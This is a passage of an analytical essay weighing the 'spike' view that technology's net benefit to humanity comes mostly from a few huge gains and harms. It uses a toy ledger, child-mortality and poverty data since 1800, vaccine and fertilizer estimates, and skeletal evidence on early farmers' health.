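# The "spike" view of technology's net effect on humanity: the case for and against

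## What it means for technology's benefits and harms to come in spikes

Technology has changed how long people live, how much they own, how large the population is and how many people a war can kill. Historians, economists and philosophers have long argued over its net effect on humanity, mostly about whether that effect is positive or negative. A separate question is whether the net effect built up through many modest improvements or came mostly from a small number of enormous gains and enormous harms.

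The spike view is that technology's net effect on humanity has been positive so far but consists mostly of a few very large gains and very large harms. The name is not standard, but people have voiced parts of the idea. In a discussion of *The technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant was very positive about most technology but unsure about the net effect of technology as a whole because of tail risks (small chances of extreme outcomes).

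Whether technology's effects come steadily or in spikes matters because people cite the historical record when they argue about new technologies, including AI. The record is a large sample of inventions and a fair guide to the next one if gains have been steady, but if they came in spikes, a handful of cases account for most of the total effect and the record is a less reliable guide.

In *Techno-Optimism*, a philosophical analysis of the optimist's position, Danaher treats technology mainly as the tools people use to solve problems and reach goals. He leaves open whether institutions count as tools. This matters when counting benefits and harms, since vaccines reach people through health services and bombs reach them through air forces. Anyone who credits technology with the benefits of vaccines despite the role of health services must also hold it responsible for the harm bombs do.

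### Compared with what, for whom, over what period

The net effect of technology is all its benefits minus all its harms, compared with a stated alternative history. Without this baseline, we can't tell what counts as a benefit or how large it is.

The benefit of the insecticide DDT depended on what else a country could use. The historian Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, recounts that Western countries banned DDT after learning what it did to food chains, which they could afford to do because other means of pest control cost only slightly more. India had no affordable substitute and went on spraying. Kranzberg cites World Health Organization figures on which DDT cut malaria in India during the 1950s and 1960s from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 a year to 1,500. Compared with the next-best option, DDT would save a rich country a modest amount of money,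 while in India it saved close to 750,000 lives a year, if it deserves the credit for the whole fall in deaths.

For technology as a whole the baseline is much harder to fix. Clancy, in *When technology goes bad*, uses an undemanding one when he argues that rising material living standards tend to help people flourish better than the feasible alternatives. Somebody who compares actual history with the same inventions under wiser governments will reach a gloomier figure from identical facts. Danaher regards this as a reason to drop such comparisons. The choice of comparison world is too fickle, he argues, and an optimist should instead hold that the good prevails over the bad in the world as it is. I doubt that this gets rid of the problem

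 entirely. To say that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail is to make a causal claim, and a causal claim compares the world with one in which the cause is missing.

The answer also depends on whose benefits and harms are counted. *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, from journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, points out that ships capable of crossing the ocean were not good for the indigenous peoples of the Western Hemisphere. A total for humanity can be positive even when whole peoples lose nearly everything, and it leaves out animals unless someone decides how much their wellbeing counts.

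Benefits and harms can also arrive at different times. Kranzberg notes that industrial technology raised workers' living standards in the long run, but that this was small comfort to the people who worked in the early mills and mines. Harm that falls on those who live through a technology's arrival, even if later generations gain, is a transition cost. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* adds that such harms can last for generations and that a long-run net figure hides them. The benefit can also come first, with the harm appearing decades later. The economic historian Mokyr (2025), in *Is Technology Our Enemy?*, gives the examples of leaded petrol, asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans, each of which solved a real problem before anyone understood the damage.

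### Three kinds of spike

"Spike" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A few technologies may account for most of the good and most of the harm that technology does. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extreme cases make up much of the total. Testing whether technology fits this pattern would require estimating the social value of many technologies on a common scale and calculating what share the largest ones hold. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement. The nearest thing is an informal exercise, Dadalogue's *The Diminishing Returns on Innovation*, which scores major inventions on their economic, human and environmental effects. Almost all of them did more good than harm by its scoring. Writing, the printing press, smallpox vaccination and penicillin stood out, while social media came out roughly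 even. The scores are one person's judgements, as the author admits. Where a score was in doubt, the author asked which invention would be worse to lose. That method ranks inventions without measuring how much they differ in value, and the spike view is a claim about the size of those differences.

Single cases are more informative. Mokyr reports that by 2000 half the nutrients in the world's crops, and 40 percent of proteins, traced back to the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. That is an enormous gain for one invention, but it also led to nitrogen pollution and dead zones in coastal waters.

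Any claim that benefits and harms are concentrated in a few technologies, however, needs a rule for what counts as one technology. Danaher distinguishes single gadgets from families of related technologies and from the totality of technological production. Fossil fuels, counted as one technology, are a huge spike in both benefit and harm, but dividing them into steam pumps, locomotives, power stations and several hundred kinds of engine replaces that spike with many middling entries, even though nothing about the world has changed.

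In a spike over time, human living standards may have stayed nearly flat for thousands of years, risen steeply for two centuries, and may now be at risk of falling again. The evidence is long-run historical data on income, lifespan and similar measures, so we don't need a rule for counting technologies. The writer Marian Tupy illustrates the flat period with an imagined person born in Sumer in 4000 BC, who would have found the technology of England at the Norman Conquest quite familiar. The steep rise began in the 18th century.

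Optimists accept all of that, so the rise does little to distinguish their view from anyone else's. A chart of the rise can also mislead, because anything that grows at a constant 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years and, on a long enough chart, looks flat and then nearly vertical. The curve would be a spike in the full sense only if it then fell, and there is no data on a fall yet, only forecasts.

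Technology's power to help and its power to harm may grow together in scale. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, draws this as two curves moving apart from zero. In his account, deeper understanding gives individuals and small groups more capability for both good and ill. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 called technological power "an ambivalent achievement" and thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Nuclear physics is the standard example, with its promise of energy and its threat of worldwide destruction.

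Nielsen offers his curves as a heuristic, without measurements behind them. Testing them would require a record of the most good and the most harm that a person, a group or a state could do with the tools of each period. Actual harms are a poor substitute for that record, because a weapon nobody has used adds a good deal to future danger but little to the count of past deaths. Large benefits also don't always come with large harms. Dadalogue, for example, scores penicillin as a very large gain with little social harm.

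### A toy ledger

Suppose history contains ten technologies. Measured against the same baseline, eight are worth +1 each, one is worth +100, and one is worth −90.

| Technologies counted | Sum |
|---|---|
| All ten | +18 |
| All except the large gain | −82 |
| All except the large harm | +108 |
| Only the large gain and the large harm | +10 |

The typical technology is good, as are nine out of ten, and the total is positive. It would stay positive even without the eight ordinary successes. The two large entries make up 190 of the 198 units of benefit and harm taken together, or 96 percent. A steady history of ten technologies worth +1.8 each would have the same total, and removing any one of them would lower it only to 16.2.

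Errors also matter more in the spiky history. If the large harm is a fifth larger than the historian estimated, at −108, the total is zero. The same proportional error in all eight small entries changes the total by 1.6.

Suppose a person judges technology by three of the ten examples, picked at random. There are 120 possible sets of three. In 56 of them neither large entry appears, so every example is +1 and technology looks mildly and reliably good. In 28 the large gain appears without the large harm, and the average is +34. In another 28 the large harm appears without the large gain, and the average is about −29. Only 8 sets contain both. Two honest people with a few examples each can easily reach opposite opinions, and neither is likely to be near the true average of +1.8.

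The ledger favours the spike view in one respect, because it treats each entry as if one could remove it without changing the others. Real technologies depend on each other, and Kranzberg remarked that technology comes in packages. If the same body of knowledge produced both the +100 and the −90, then "+108 without the large harm" is correct arithmetic, but history could not have gone that way.

### Optimists, pessimists and Kranzberg's law

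Techno-optimism ordinarily means the view that technology generally makes, and has made, the world better. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) defends a strong version. He argues that technology and markets have formed an "upward spiral" for hundreds of years, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. He holds that change happens only on the margin, though many marginal changes can add up to a large one. He also lists "existential risk" among the names for what he sees as a campaign against technology. On this view, large harms are temporary problems that the next round of invention solves.

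One of his arguments rests on work by the economist William Nordhaus, which found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the economic value it creates, while the rest goes to society. This is a serious point about benefits that inventors' profits leave out, but harms go uncounted in the same way. Mokyr argues that where an industry used up clean air or a stable climate without paying, economists' estimates of past productivity growth are too high. He still concludes that the world needs more technology, along with better institutions.

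*The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* replies that even if technology has been good on net, it doesn't follow that each technology is good, and gives cigarettes, crack and fentanyl as counterexamples. The toy ledger shows that it is also a mistake to conclude, because nearly every technology is good, that the total must be good or that a single new technology could not reverse it.

Techno-pessimism is the view that technology has generally made the world worse. Its defenders point to atrocities against people and animals, new threats of self-destruction, and doubts about whether modern people are any happier. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) similarly argues that the prevailing idea of progress ignores or plays down the scale of its side effects. Such pessimists tend to see the damage as structural and continuous, which puts them closer to Andreessen on how technology's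 effects are spread over time. The spike view agrees with the optimists that the net effect has been positive so far, but disagrees with both camps about how it came about.

Kranzberg's First Law is harder to place. Kranzberg told the Society for the History of Technology in 1985 that "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different settings. In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), the historian Eric Schatzberg complains that this is little more than the old idea of unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim that technology is human action and so carries human values, both good and evil.

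On either reading, the law is compatible with any total, because it doesn't address how large the benefits and harms are. But it does complicate the ledger, because if DDT had a different value in Ohio than in India, no technology has one value that holds everywhere, and each entry is already a sum over places and uses.

### Danaher's argument for techno-optimism

Danaher sets out what an optimist would have to show. His definition is more demanding than the ordinary one: the good does or will prevail over the bad, and technology plays a key role in ensuring it. If both halves are probably true, then techno-optimism is the correct stance. That conditional follows from the definition. The work falls to four further premises:

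- **Facts premise:** the present or future facts are probably such and such.
- **Value premise:** certain agreed criteria determine whether the good prevails.
- **Evaluation premise:** judged by those criteria, the facts show that the good probably prevails.
- **Technology premise:** technology probably plays a key role in making that so.

A believer in spikes can accept most of the facts that optimists cite about the present. Danaher's leading example of an optimist is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who documents improvements in life expectancy, child survival, poverty and much else over 250 to 300 years. The spike view adds that these improvements may have come from only a few sources, and that the list of harms has to be as complete as the list of benefits. It also gives reason to reject any premise about the future that simply extends the trend. Danaher reports a similar criticism by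 Michael Keary, that models of climate policy assume smooth technological growth when past growth was uneven and owed something to luck. Keary's criticism concerns when inventions arrive, however, and doesn't show that their value is uneven too.

The spike view doesn't require any particular values, but its verdict is unusually sensitive to them, because changing how much one kind of harm counts can change the size of the largest item being weighed. This weakens a strategy Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm", in which the optimist picks many criteria and argues that things have improved on every one. Improvement on twenty measures is impressive if they have similar weight and nothing important is missing, but a single omitted harm could outweigh them all if it is large enough.

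The *evaluation* premise still holds for the present, but in a weaker form. A positive net effect doesn't establish the premise. If technology raised the state of the world from −100 to −50, its net effect would be +50, but the bad would still outweigh the good. When the total is a small difference between two large numbers, we should also be less confident in it than the number of successes suggests.

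The *technology* premise weakens as well. Danaher concedes that material technology alone cannot justify optimism, because people can invent destructive things too. A society also needs institutions that generate ideas, select among them and turn the chosen ones into working devices. Markets, democracies, scientific bodies and regulators all do some of the selecting, but none selects specifically for what makes the good prevail. A selection system that gets nine choices in ten right is very good if benefits and harms are steady, but if they come in spikes, the one wrong choice could do more harm than the other nine do good.

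Danaher rejects strong techno-optimism, which holds that the good is certain to prevail by a long way and that technology is enough to ensure it. He defends a modest version based on human agency: it is at least possible that technology will help the good prevail, the outcome depends partly on collective effort, and believing this makes people more likely to act. The spike view is compatible with all of these claims except perhaps the last. Danaher supports that claim with psychological studies of individuals, such as patients with HIV or breast cancer who did better when they believed they could affect the outcome. Whether confidence has the same effect on whole societies is an open question, especially when one mistake can outweigh many successes. Danaher also says that optimists must act with caution and build institutions as well as believe in them, and under the spike view his case depends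 mostly on that condition.

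## How much better technology has made human lives since 1800

Around 43 percent of children born in 1800 died before they turned five, compared with fewer than 4 percent in 2024. Optimists about technology have no stronger evidence than this decline, because nearly every theory of a good life treats the death of a small child as important, and because child mortality fell in every country.

The figure for 1800 comes from Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions and why it matters* (2016). UNICEF's *Child survival* gives the recent child mortality rate as 37.4 deaths per 1,000 births, down from 93.5 in 1990. Other measures of welfare also improved over these two centuries.

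| Measure, for the world as a whole | Early value | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns who die before age five | about 43% (1800) | 3.7% (2024) |
| Life expectancy at birth | under 30 years (1800) | 73 years (2023) |
| People in extreme poverty | nearly 80% (1820) | 10.4% (2024) |
| Income per person, in 2011 dollars | about $1,100 a year (1820) | over $15,000 a year (2018) |
| People over 15 who can read and write | about 10% (1820) | 87% |

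Our World in Data also gives the figures for literacy and for poverty in 1820, and its pages *Twice as long* and *Life expectancy* give the lifespans. The latest poverty figure is from the World Bank (2026). The incomes are approximate values from the Maddison Project, a group of economic historians who estimate the output of past economies.

Almost all of the gain in life expectancy since 1800 came after 1900. The global average was a little under 30 years in 1800, 32 in 1900 and 73 in 2023. In 1950 the improvement was still mostly limited to a few regions. A newborn in Norway could expect to live 72 years and a newborn in Mali 26, and about half the world's people lived in extreme poverty. By 2019 global life expectancy was higher than Norway's had been in 1950. For most of humanity, then, most of the improvement in living conditions happened within about one lifetime.

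Progress has slowed in recent years. According to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), the death rate of under-fives fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since. The rate would halve in about 18 years at the earlier pace, but would take about 46 at the current one. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026), written for the World Bank, reports that progress against extreme poverty is at its weakest in decades and that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is growing. Neither trend means the world as a whole is moving back towards the conditions of 1800.

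### Where the early figures come from

There are no worldwide records of child mortality from 1800. Sweden founded the first national statistical office in 1749, and its records show that 40 percent of children died before the age of 15 between 1750 and 1780. For most other places, historians rely on parish registers, scattered local studies and skeletons. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) brings this evidence together, drawing mainly on a collection by Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson. It shows that about half of all children died before adulthood in many societies, including an average of 49 percent across 17 hunter-gatherer societies.

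Volk and Atkinson think such figures are probably too low, since many infants died before anyone recorded them and small bones decay quickly. Birth rates and population growth also point to high mortality. Couples in the past commonly had five, six or more children, yet the world's population grew by only 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700. If couples have six children on average and the population stays level, only about two of the six go on to have children of their own.

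Figures for individual countries in 1800 are much less reliable. Many come from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, which sometimes estimated child mortality from infant mortality or life expectancy. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* excludes the figures that Gapminder labelled "Guesstimate" and those modelled from life expectancy. The standard source for life expectancy is Riley's *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001* (2005), which draws on more than 700 works. Our World in Data considered the country estimates for 1800 so uncertain that its map shows only that life expectancy was below 40 years in every country.

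Even if the true child death rate in 1800 was 33 percent and not 43, it has since fallen to about a ninth of that. The changes in income and poverty are less certain. A death in 1800 was the same kind of event as a death now, but comparing an income in 1820 with one today requires putting a price on goods that people then grew at home and on goods that didn't exist yet. The long-run poverty estimates, by the historian Michail Moatsos, do count the food that families grew for themselves. But the World Bank has changed its poverty line since he produced them (it is now $3 per person per day), so the first and last figures in that row of the table are only roughly comparable.

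Present-day child mortality figures are also partly estimates. Only about 60 countries have registration systems that record all births and deaths. Elsewhere, survey teams ask women which of their children have survived, and statisticians fit a trend to the answers. UNICEF reports that low-income countries account for 31 percent of under-five deaths but only 14 percent of the data since 1990. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the countries with the highest child mortality.

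### How much of the gain technology caused

All of these numbers compare the present with the past, and a good deal besides technology changed after 1800.

Our World in Data credits the early fall in deaths mostly to rising prosperity, public health measures and changes in social life, with better housing, sanitation and diets all contributing. Medicine was not the main cause at first. Riley (2005), in *The Timing and Pace of Health Transitions around the World*, found that countries where health began to improve later improved faster. People usually explain this by the spread of Western medicine, but Riley points out that life expectancy also rose rapidly between 1920 and 1950, largely before antibiotics or modern vaccines were available.

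Riley's timing counts against the idea that a handful of medical breakthroughs explain most of the gain, but it isn't evidence against technology. Sewers, water pipes, railways that carry grain and the machinery that makes cheap soap are all technology, and technology was also behind a good part of the rising prosperity. The early part of the gain looks more like the combined effect of many improvements, which is closer to Andreessen's picture of change at the margin than to the spike view.

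For the later part, two inventions have had enough study for someone to put a number on them.

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock et al., 2024) estimates that vaccination against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths in the fifty years after 1974, when the World Health Organization launched its global immunization programme. Of the deaths averted, 146 million were of children under five. The estimate is the difference between modelled deaths with the vaccinations people actually received and modelled deaths with no vaccination. The paper also estimates that vaccination explains about 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the period.

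The baseline here is a world with no vaccination against these diseases, but where incomes, clean water and hospitals develop as they actually did. This probably overstates the benefit of vaccines a little, since people without them would have tried harder to isolate and treat the sick. But the 14 diseases don't include smallpox, which vaccination had almost eradicated by the time the period began.

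The measles vaccine accounts for about 94 million of the 154 million deaths averted, or 61 percent, which is more than the other 13 vaccines combined. Nobody has compared the effects of technology as a whole on a common scale like this.

Vaccines are estimated to explain 40 percent of a more recent fall in mortality, but their share of the fall in child deaths since 1800 looks much smaller. The 4.9 million deaths of children under five in 2024 imply about 131 million births. At the death rate of 1800, about 56 million of those children would have died, or around 51 million more. The vaccines in the estimate averted about 3 million such deaths a year on average, roughly 6 percent of that gap. This arithmetic is rough, and the result depends on which advances we imagine removing first, because losing the measles vaccine would kill far more children in a world as hungry and dirty as that of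 1800.

The second case is nitrogen fertilizer, made from ammonia produced by the Haber-Bosch process. The Consilience Project, which is critical of the usual story of progress, accepts that almost two-fifths of the people now alive, or more than 3 billion, would not exist without it. Such estimates go back largely to the geographer Vaclav Smil. People need protein, which contains nitrogen, and nearly all of that nitrogen comes from crops, either directly or through animals. One can therefore add up the nitrogen that reaches the world's fields from fertilizer, manure, legumes and rain, work out the share that came from factories, and estimate how many people the rest could feed.

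The baseline is today's farming and diets with synthetic nitrogen removed and not replaced. If Haber-Bosch had never existed, people would have adapted by planting more beans and clover, wasting less manure, feeding less grain to animals and ploughing up more forest. It is unclear how many people they could have fed, but the number is probably larger than the simple subtraction gives, though they would have needed more land and had poorer diets. Vaccines saved people who had already been born, whereas most of the people who depend on fertilizer would never have been born without it, because populations would have grown more slowly. Whether an additional life is a benefit in the same sense as a rescued one is a question for population ethics.

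We also cannot add the two results together, because some of those 146 million children have lived on crops grown with synthetic nitrogen and would be counted in both estimates.

On the evidence so far, the gains from technology since 1800 are concentrated, though less sharply than the spike view requires. They look like a few spikes on top of a broad rise. Fertilizer alone produced a very large gain by any reasonable baseline, and so did the measles vaccine. But the long fall in child deaths, which is the best evidence for the optimistic case, had many causes.

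### Invention and political struggle

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer a rival explanation in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that new technology does not bring shared prosperity by itself. They say most people today are better off than their ancestors because workers and citizens in industrial societies organized, challenged the elites who had controlled the choice of technology, and forced them to share the gains.

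Many economists expect wages to rise with productivity, because more productive firms want to hire more workers and have to compete for them. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that this holds only under certain conditions. Wages depend on how much an additional worker adds to output, and a machine that replaces workers can raise output per worker without giving employers a reason to hire more. Even when an additional worker does add more, workers with no bargaining power may see little of the gain. Whether workers benefit therefore depends on which technologies a society develops and who has the power to claim the gains. One of their main examples is the first generations of English factory workers, when the gains went to others.

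Unions, voters and reformers can deserve credit for improving human lives without reducing the credit due to technology, because the gains may have needed both. Suppose that in some society invention alone would add 1 unit of welfare, good institutions alone would add 1, and both together would add 10. If the society had both, losing either would remove 9 units. Nine-tenths of the gain depends on invention and nine-tenths depends on institutions, so it makes no sense to ask how to divide the credit between them.

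The record of child mortality fits this pattern fairly well. Ancient Rome, imperial China, medieval Japan and bands of hunter-gatherers had very different institutions, but all of them lost about half their children. Our World in Data finds no indication that any society before the modern period made large and lasting progress against child mortality. People tried to treat disease, but European surgeons, for example, bled their patients for almost two thousand years, which only did harm. Political institutions could do little for sick children while nobody knew what made them sick. However, this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of technology from those of institutions, since none of these societies had a modern democracy or welfare state either.

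Anyone can now look up how to make or use vaccines, antibiotics and oral rehydration, yet a child born in the country with the highest death rate is 57 times as likely to die before age five as one born in the country with the lowest. Countries that the World Bank classes as fragile or in conflict have a quarter of the world's births and half of its under-five deaths. Mahler likewise names conflict and weak governance as common reasons that poverty is growing in many poor countries.

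Acemoglu and Johnson therefore treat technology's contribution as real but conditional. Mokyr, an optimist, agrees in *Technopessimism Is Bunk* (2013) that technology alone cannot provide material progress, but adds that other sources of economic progress soon tend to fizzle out without it. The two sides differ on how reliably the necessary conditions arise. Mokyr sees a self-correcting process in which each invention's side effects prompt the next. Acemoglu and Johnson think nothing guarantees that the people a technology harms will have the power to change its course, and in their historical cases gaining that power often took generations.

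The spike view implies that the size of a gain depends partly on what people do after the invention is made. The measles vaccine has been a huge gain because governments and charities paid to deliver it to poor countries. If they hadn't, it would have been a medium-sized gain for rich countries.

### Better for whom, and by which measures?

In *Has life gotten better?*, the grant-maker and blogger Holden Karnofsky reviewed every chart on Our World in Data and listed those that bear on the quality of life, whether or not they were favourable. He found impressive and consistent improvement in poverty, hunger, physical health and education over the industrial era, and improvement with caveats in violence. Discrimination had declined, as had working hours in the rich countries that kept records. Deaths from drug use had risen since 1990 and obesity since 1975, while limited data suggested that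 mental health was mostly flat. He concluded that life has become better for humans, especially in what are now rich countries, but not for animals, because of factory farming.

In the overview of the same series, Karnofsky objects to treating the improvement as a long and robust pattern that we can expect to continue. He argues that it is mostly an observation about a few hundred years. His rough guess is that life got worse when people took up farming, and that the trend between then and the Industrial Revolution is very unclear.

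The Consilience Project is more hostile, arguing that optimists have cherry-picked the standard measures (lifespan, poverty, education and violence) from a much more ambiguous body of data. Some of its specific points are weak. It says that a good part of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer infant deaths, and that people in earlier ages who survived childhood often grew old. The first point is correct, but fewer infant deaths are themselves a gain, and Our World in Data notes that life expectancy has risen at every age. The Consilience Project also complains that poverty measures ignore what people grew or foraged for themselves, but Moatsos's estimates include it.

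The Consilience Project sees almost no reduction in poverty over thirty years at a line of $6.85 a day, and says that about as many people live in extreme poverty now as in 1800. Our World in Data finds that poverty has fallen whichever line one picks. They can both be right, because the Consilience Project is counting poor people and Our World in Data is measuring their share of the population. About 800 million people were extremely poor in 1800, which was four-fifths of a population of roughly one billion. About the same number are extremely poor today, but they make up only a tenth of the population. The number of people who are not extremely poor has grown from perhaps 200 million to more than 7 billion. Higher lines give a similar result. The World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025) estimates that 3.7 billion people, about 45 percent of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day.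 The same number would have been about 70 percent of humanity in 1990.

Whether the number or the share matters more is partly a moral question. Most people would look at the share, but someone who thinks that happy people elsewhere don't make up for the harm of each person in misery would look at the number and see two centuries without progress.

The charge of selection still has some force. States and churches have long recorded deaths, and later they recorded heights and school enrolments, so we have long series for these measures. Nobody in 1800 measured loneliness or whether people found their work meaningful, and Karnofsky marks job satisfaction and meaning as unknown. The favourable measures also overlap, so five of them amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. When fewer children die, life expectancy rises too, and a fall in extreme poverty is largely a rise in the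 incomes of the poorest.

The largest omission is how people feel about their lives. The Consilience Project reports that general happiness and trust have been declining for decades, and that suicide among children and teenagers has risen dramatically over the last twenty years. Its evidence comes mostly from rich countries, above all the United States. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy (2025) cites worldwide Gallup polling, which asks people to rate their present and future lives from 0 to 10. Gallup counts people as thriving if they answer at least 7 for the present and at least 8 for five years ahead. The thriving share has risen by 10 percentage points since 2007, despite a financial crisis and a pandemic. Karnofsky adds that life satisfaction in Europe has risen since 1973 and that people in richer countries report more of it. He found no clear trend in depression since 1990.

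None of these surveys goes back close to 1800. Suicide is the only indicator of despair with a long record, and in the countries that kept one, rates have fluctuated but stayed mostly level since the late 19th century. More recently the worldwide rate has dropped, and the Global Burden of Disease project, which compiles health statistics for every country, estimates that it was about 40 percent lower in 2021 than in 1990 after adjustment for age. Karnofsky takes the long flat record as a sign that alienation and loss of meaning are not especially modern. The record is also a problem for optimists, who might have expected people with ten times the income and far fewer dead children to kill themselves less often. It is probably weak evidence either way, because suicides are a small fraction of deaths and their number depends on which poisons and weapons are available and on how willing officials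 are to record the cause.

Ratings of life on a ladder scale have a similar weakness. People may judge their lives against their neighbours' and raise their idea of the best possible life as everyone grows richer, so scores could stay level while life improved. Surveys can also only reach the living. About 43 of every hundred children born in 1800 died before the age of five, and no average of life satisfaction would include them.

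## Farming and early factories: long gains, costly beginnings

Comparing 1800 with today leaves out most of the people who lived in between, some of whom suffered the harms of the improvement without seeing much of the benefit. The post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that this is the usual pattern. It says that farming and industry, which it considers the two largest technological changes in history, each at first harmed the vast majority of the people they affected. The post accepts the long-run benefits, but roughly estimates that the bad period lasted 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry.

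According to the post, the first effects of both changes were welcome because farming produced more food and industry produced jobs and cheap goods. The knock-on effects were malnutrition and larger wars in farming societies, and pollution and disease in industrial towns.

### Shorter farmers

The first farmers left no written records, but their bones and teeth give some evidence of how they lived. A child who is often hungry or ill grows less, so adult height is a rough guide to conditions in childhood. Illness can also interrupt the growth of a tooth and leave a permanent defect in the enamel.

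In the 1980s researchers found that people in many places had become shorter, and had more bone disease, as they took up farming. Later studies have largely confirmed this, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review that attributes the change to famine, a narrower diet and the infections of settled villages. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a literature survey that found declining height in 14 separate analyses, covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. But in some regions height stayed level or rose, and some of the less clear-cut cases involved wet-rice farming, which has higher yields.

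The size of the loss also varied. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports an estimate that men in South Asia became about 9 cm shorter, but cautions that uneven data make regions hard to compare. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* also describes enamel defects, a sign of interrupted growth, in South Asian teeth from the period when agriculture emerged.

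Height depends on ancestry as well as food, however, and farming changed who lived in Europe. Using ancient DNA, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* tried to separate the two influences by comparing the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights their genes predicted. Relative to earlier people, those of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than their genes predicted. Once the researchers also allowed for wider differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the two periods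 did not differ. In the simpler analysis, people of the Iron Age had regained 3.27 cm. European farmers may therefore have made up most of their lost height more than 2,000 years ago, well before the end of the post's 10,000 years.

In the largest comparison, of 3,507 skeletons from 366 archaeological sites in seven regions, bodies in many regions were already getting smaller before farming began. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* dates the reduction to the end of the Ice Age and the millennia just after it. Farming may have made the decline worse, but it can't have started it in those regions.

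A shorter skeleton does not always belong to a less healthy person. The main dispute about old bones concerns the Osteological Paradox, which Wood and colleagues set out in 1992. Bones take time to react to disease, so a lesion shows that the person survived for a while. Suppose the same infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the poorer village, 70 die within days, before their bones can change, and 30 recover with lesions. In the better-fed village, 20 die and 80 recover with lesions. An archaeologist who later digs up both cemeteries will find far more diseased bones from the better-fed village, because more of its children survived.

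McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, complain that many researchers mention this problem in passing and then interpret bones as they always have. Some evidence supports the usual interpretation. Among Ancestral Puebloans in North America, people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. But in medieval London, people with healed lesions lived longer than their peers, while those with active lesions died sooner, so a simple count of lesions would mix the two groups.

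The paradox affects height as well. If farming had kept more frail children alive, average adult height would have fallen even though health had improved. But farmers seem to have lost about as many children as foragers, so there is little sign that more frail children survived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests another possible explanation for a fall in height, which is that early Mediterranean farmers had children at shorter intervals and their bodies put energy into reproduction and fighting disease at the expense of growth.

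Early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers in many places. The evidence is less conclusive than it might seem from the number of studies, because most measure the same thing and nearly all face the same objections.

### Was forager life better?

Karnofsky answers the title question of *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* with "Ehhhh". His complaint against farming is mostly about power. Nomads have trouble accumulating wealth and tend to have little formal hierarchy, whereas settled societies had permanent leaders and often slaves. He guesses that violent death was about twice as common in settled societies. He also looked for ways the change to farming quickly helped the average person and found no clear ones. His figures for men's average height before farming, 1.60 to 1.68 metres, overlap with those for Europeans thousands of years later. Recent hunter-gatherers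 live around 35 years on average, about as long as Swedes did in the 18th century.

Karnofsky acknowledges that the evidence for this verdict is thin. He assumes that three-quarters of people were nomadic before farming because that is the middle of a range from half to all. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy closer to 20 years than 35. If they are right, health may have improved slowly through most of history, and Karnofsky would move towards the view that things were getting better all along. He calls the thousands of years between the spread of farming and about 1300 CE the "mystery period" because there is so little data on how people lived.

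Many foragers seem to have killed one another often and seen about half their children die. This is one reply to gloomy accounts of farming, but farmers lost children at about the same rate and may have killed one another more. The reply is good evidence that early farmers hadn't given up a paradise, but it doesn't show that farming improved their lives. Recent foragers are also a doubtful guide to ancient ones, since many survive only on land that nobody else wanted.

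The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris poses a more serious challenge. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) argues that people have been growing richer for at least 45,000 years, with interruptions, contrary to scholars who think that almost nothing improved before 1800. He measures prosperity by the energy people capture and use. In 1990 dollars, he puts a typical forager's consumption at about $1.10 a day and a typical ancient peasant's at about $2.00. He also estimates that goods such as houses and household possessions roughly tripled over the four to six thousand years before 1500 CE.

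But he agrees that diets and health were typically no better in the time of Columbus than in 4000 BCE. So he disagrees with Karnofsky less than he seems to. Karnofsky accepts that incomes rose in some sense and asks whether people were better off for it. A peasant family could have a sturdier house and more pots than a forager family, and still be shorter, more often ill and controlled by a landlord.

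The change was also so slow that hardly anyone can have noticed a decline. Morris reports that domesticated cereals took more than three thousand years, or about 120 generations, to replace wild ones in the Middle East. Each step probably made sense to the people who took it, because domesticated cereals often yield twice as many calories as wild ones for the same labour. As the population grew, going back to foraging became impossible for most people. If the evidence from bones is only slightly misleading, farmers did have worse lives than people who lived long before them, but few individuals can have gone from a better life to a worse one because of farming.

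### Wages, heights and deaths in industrial Britain

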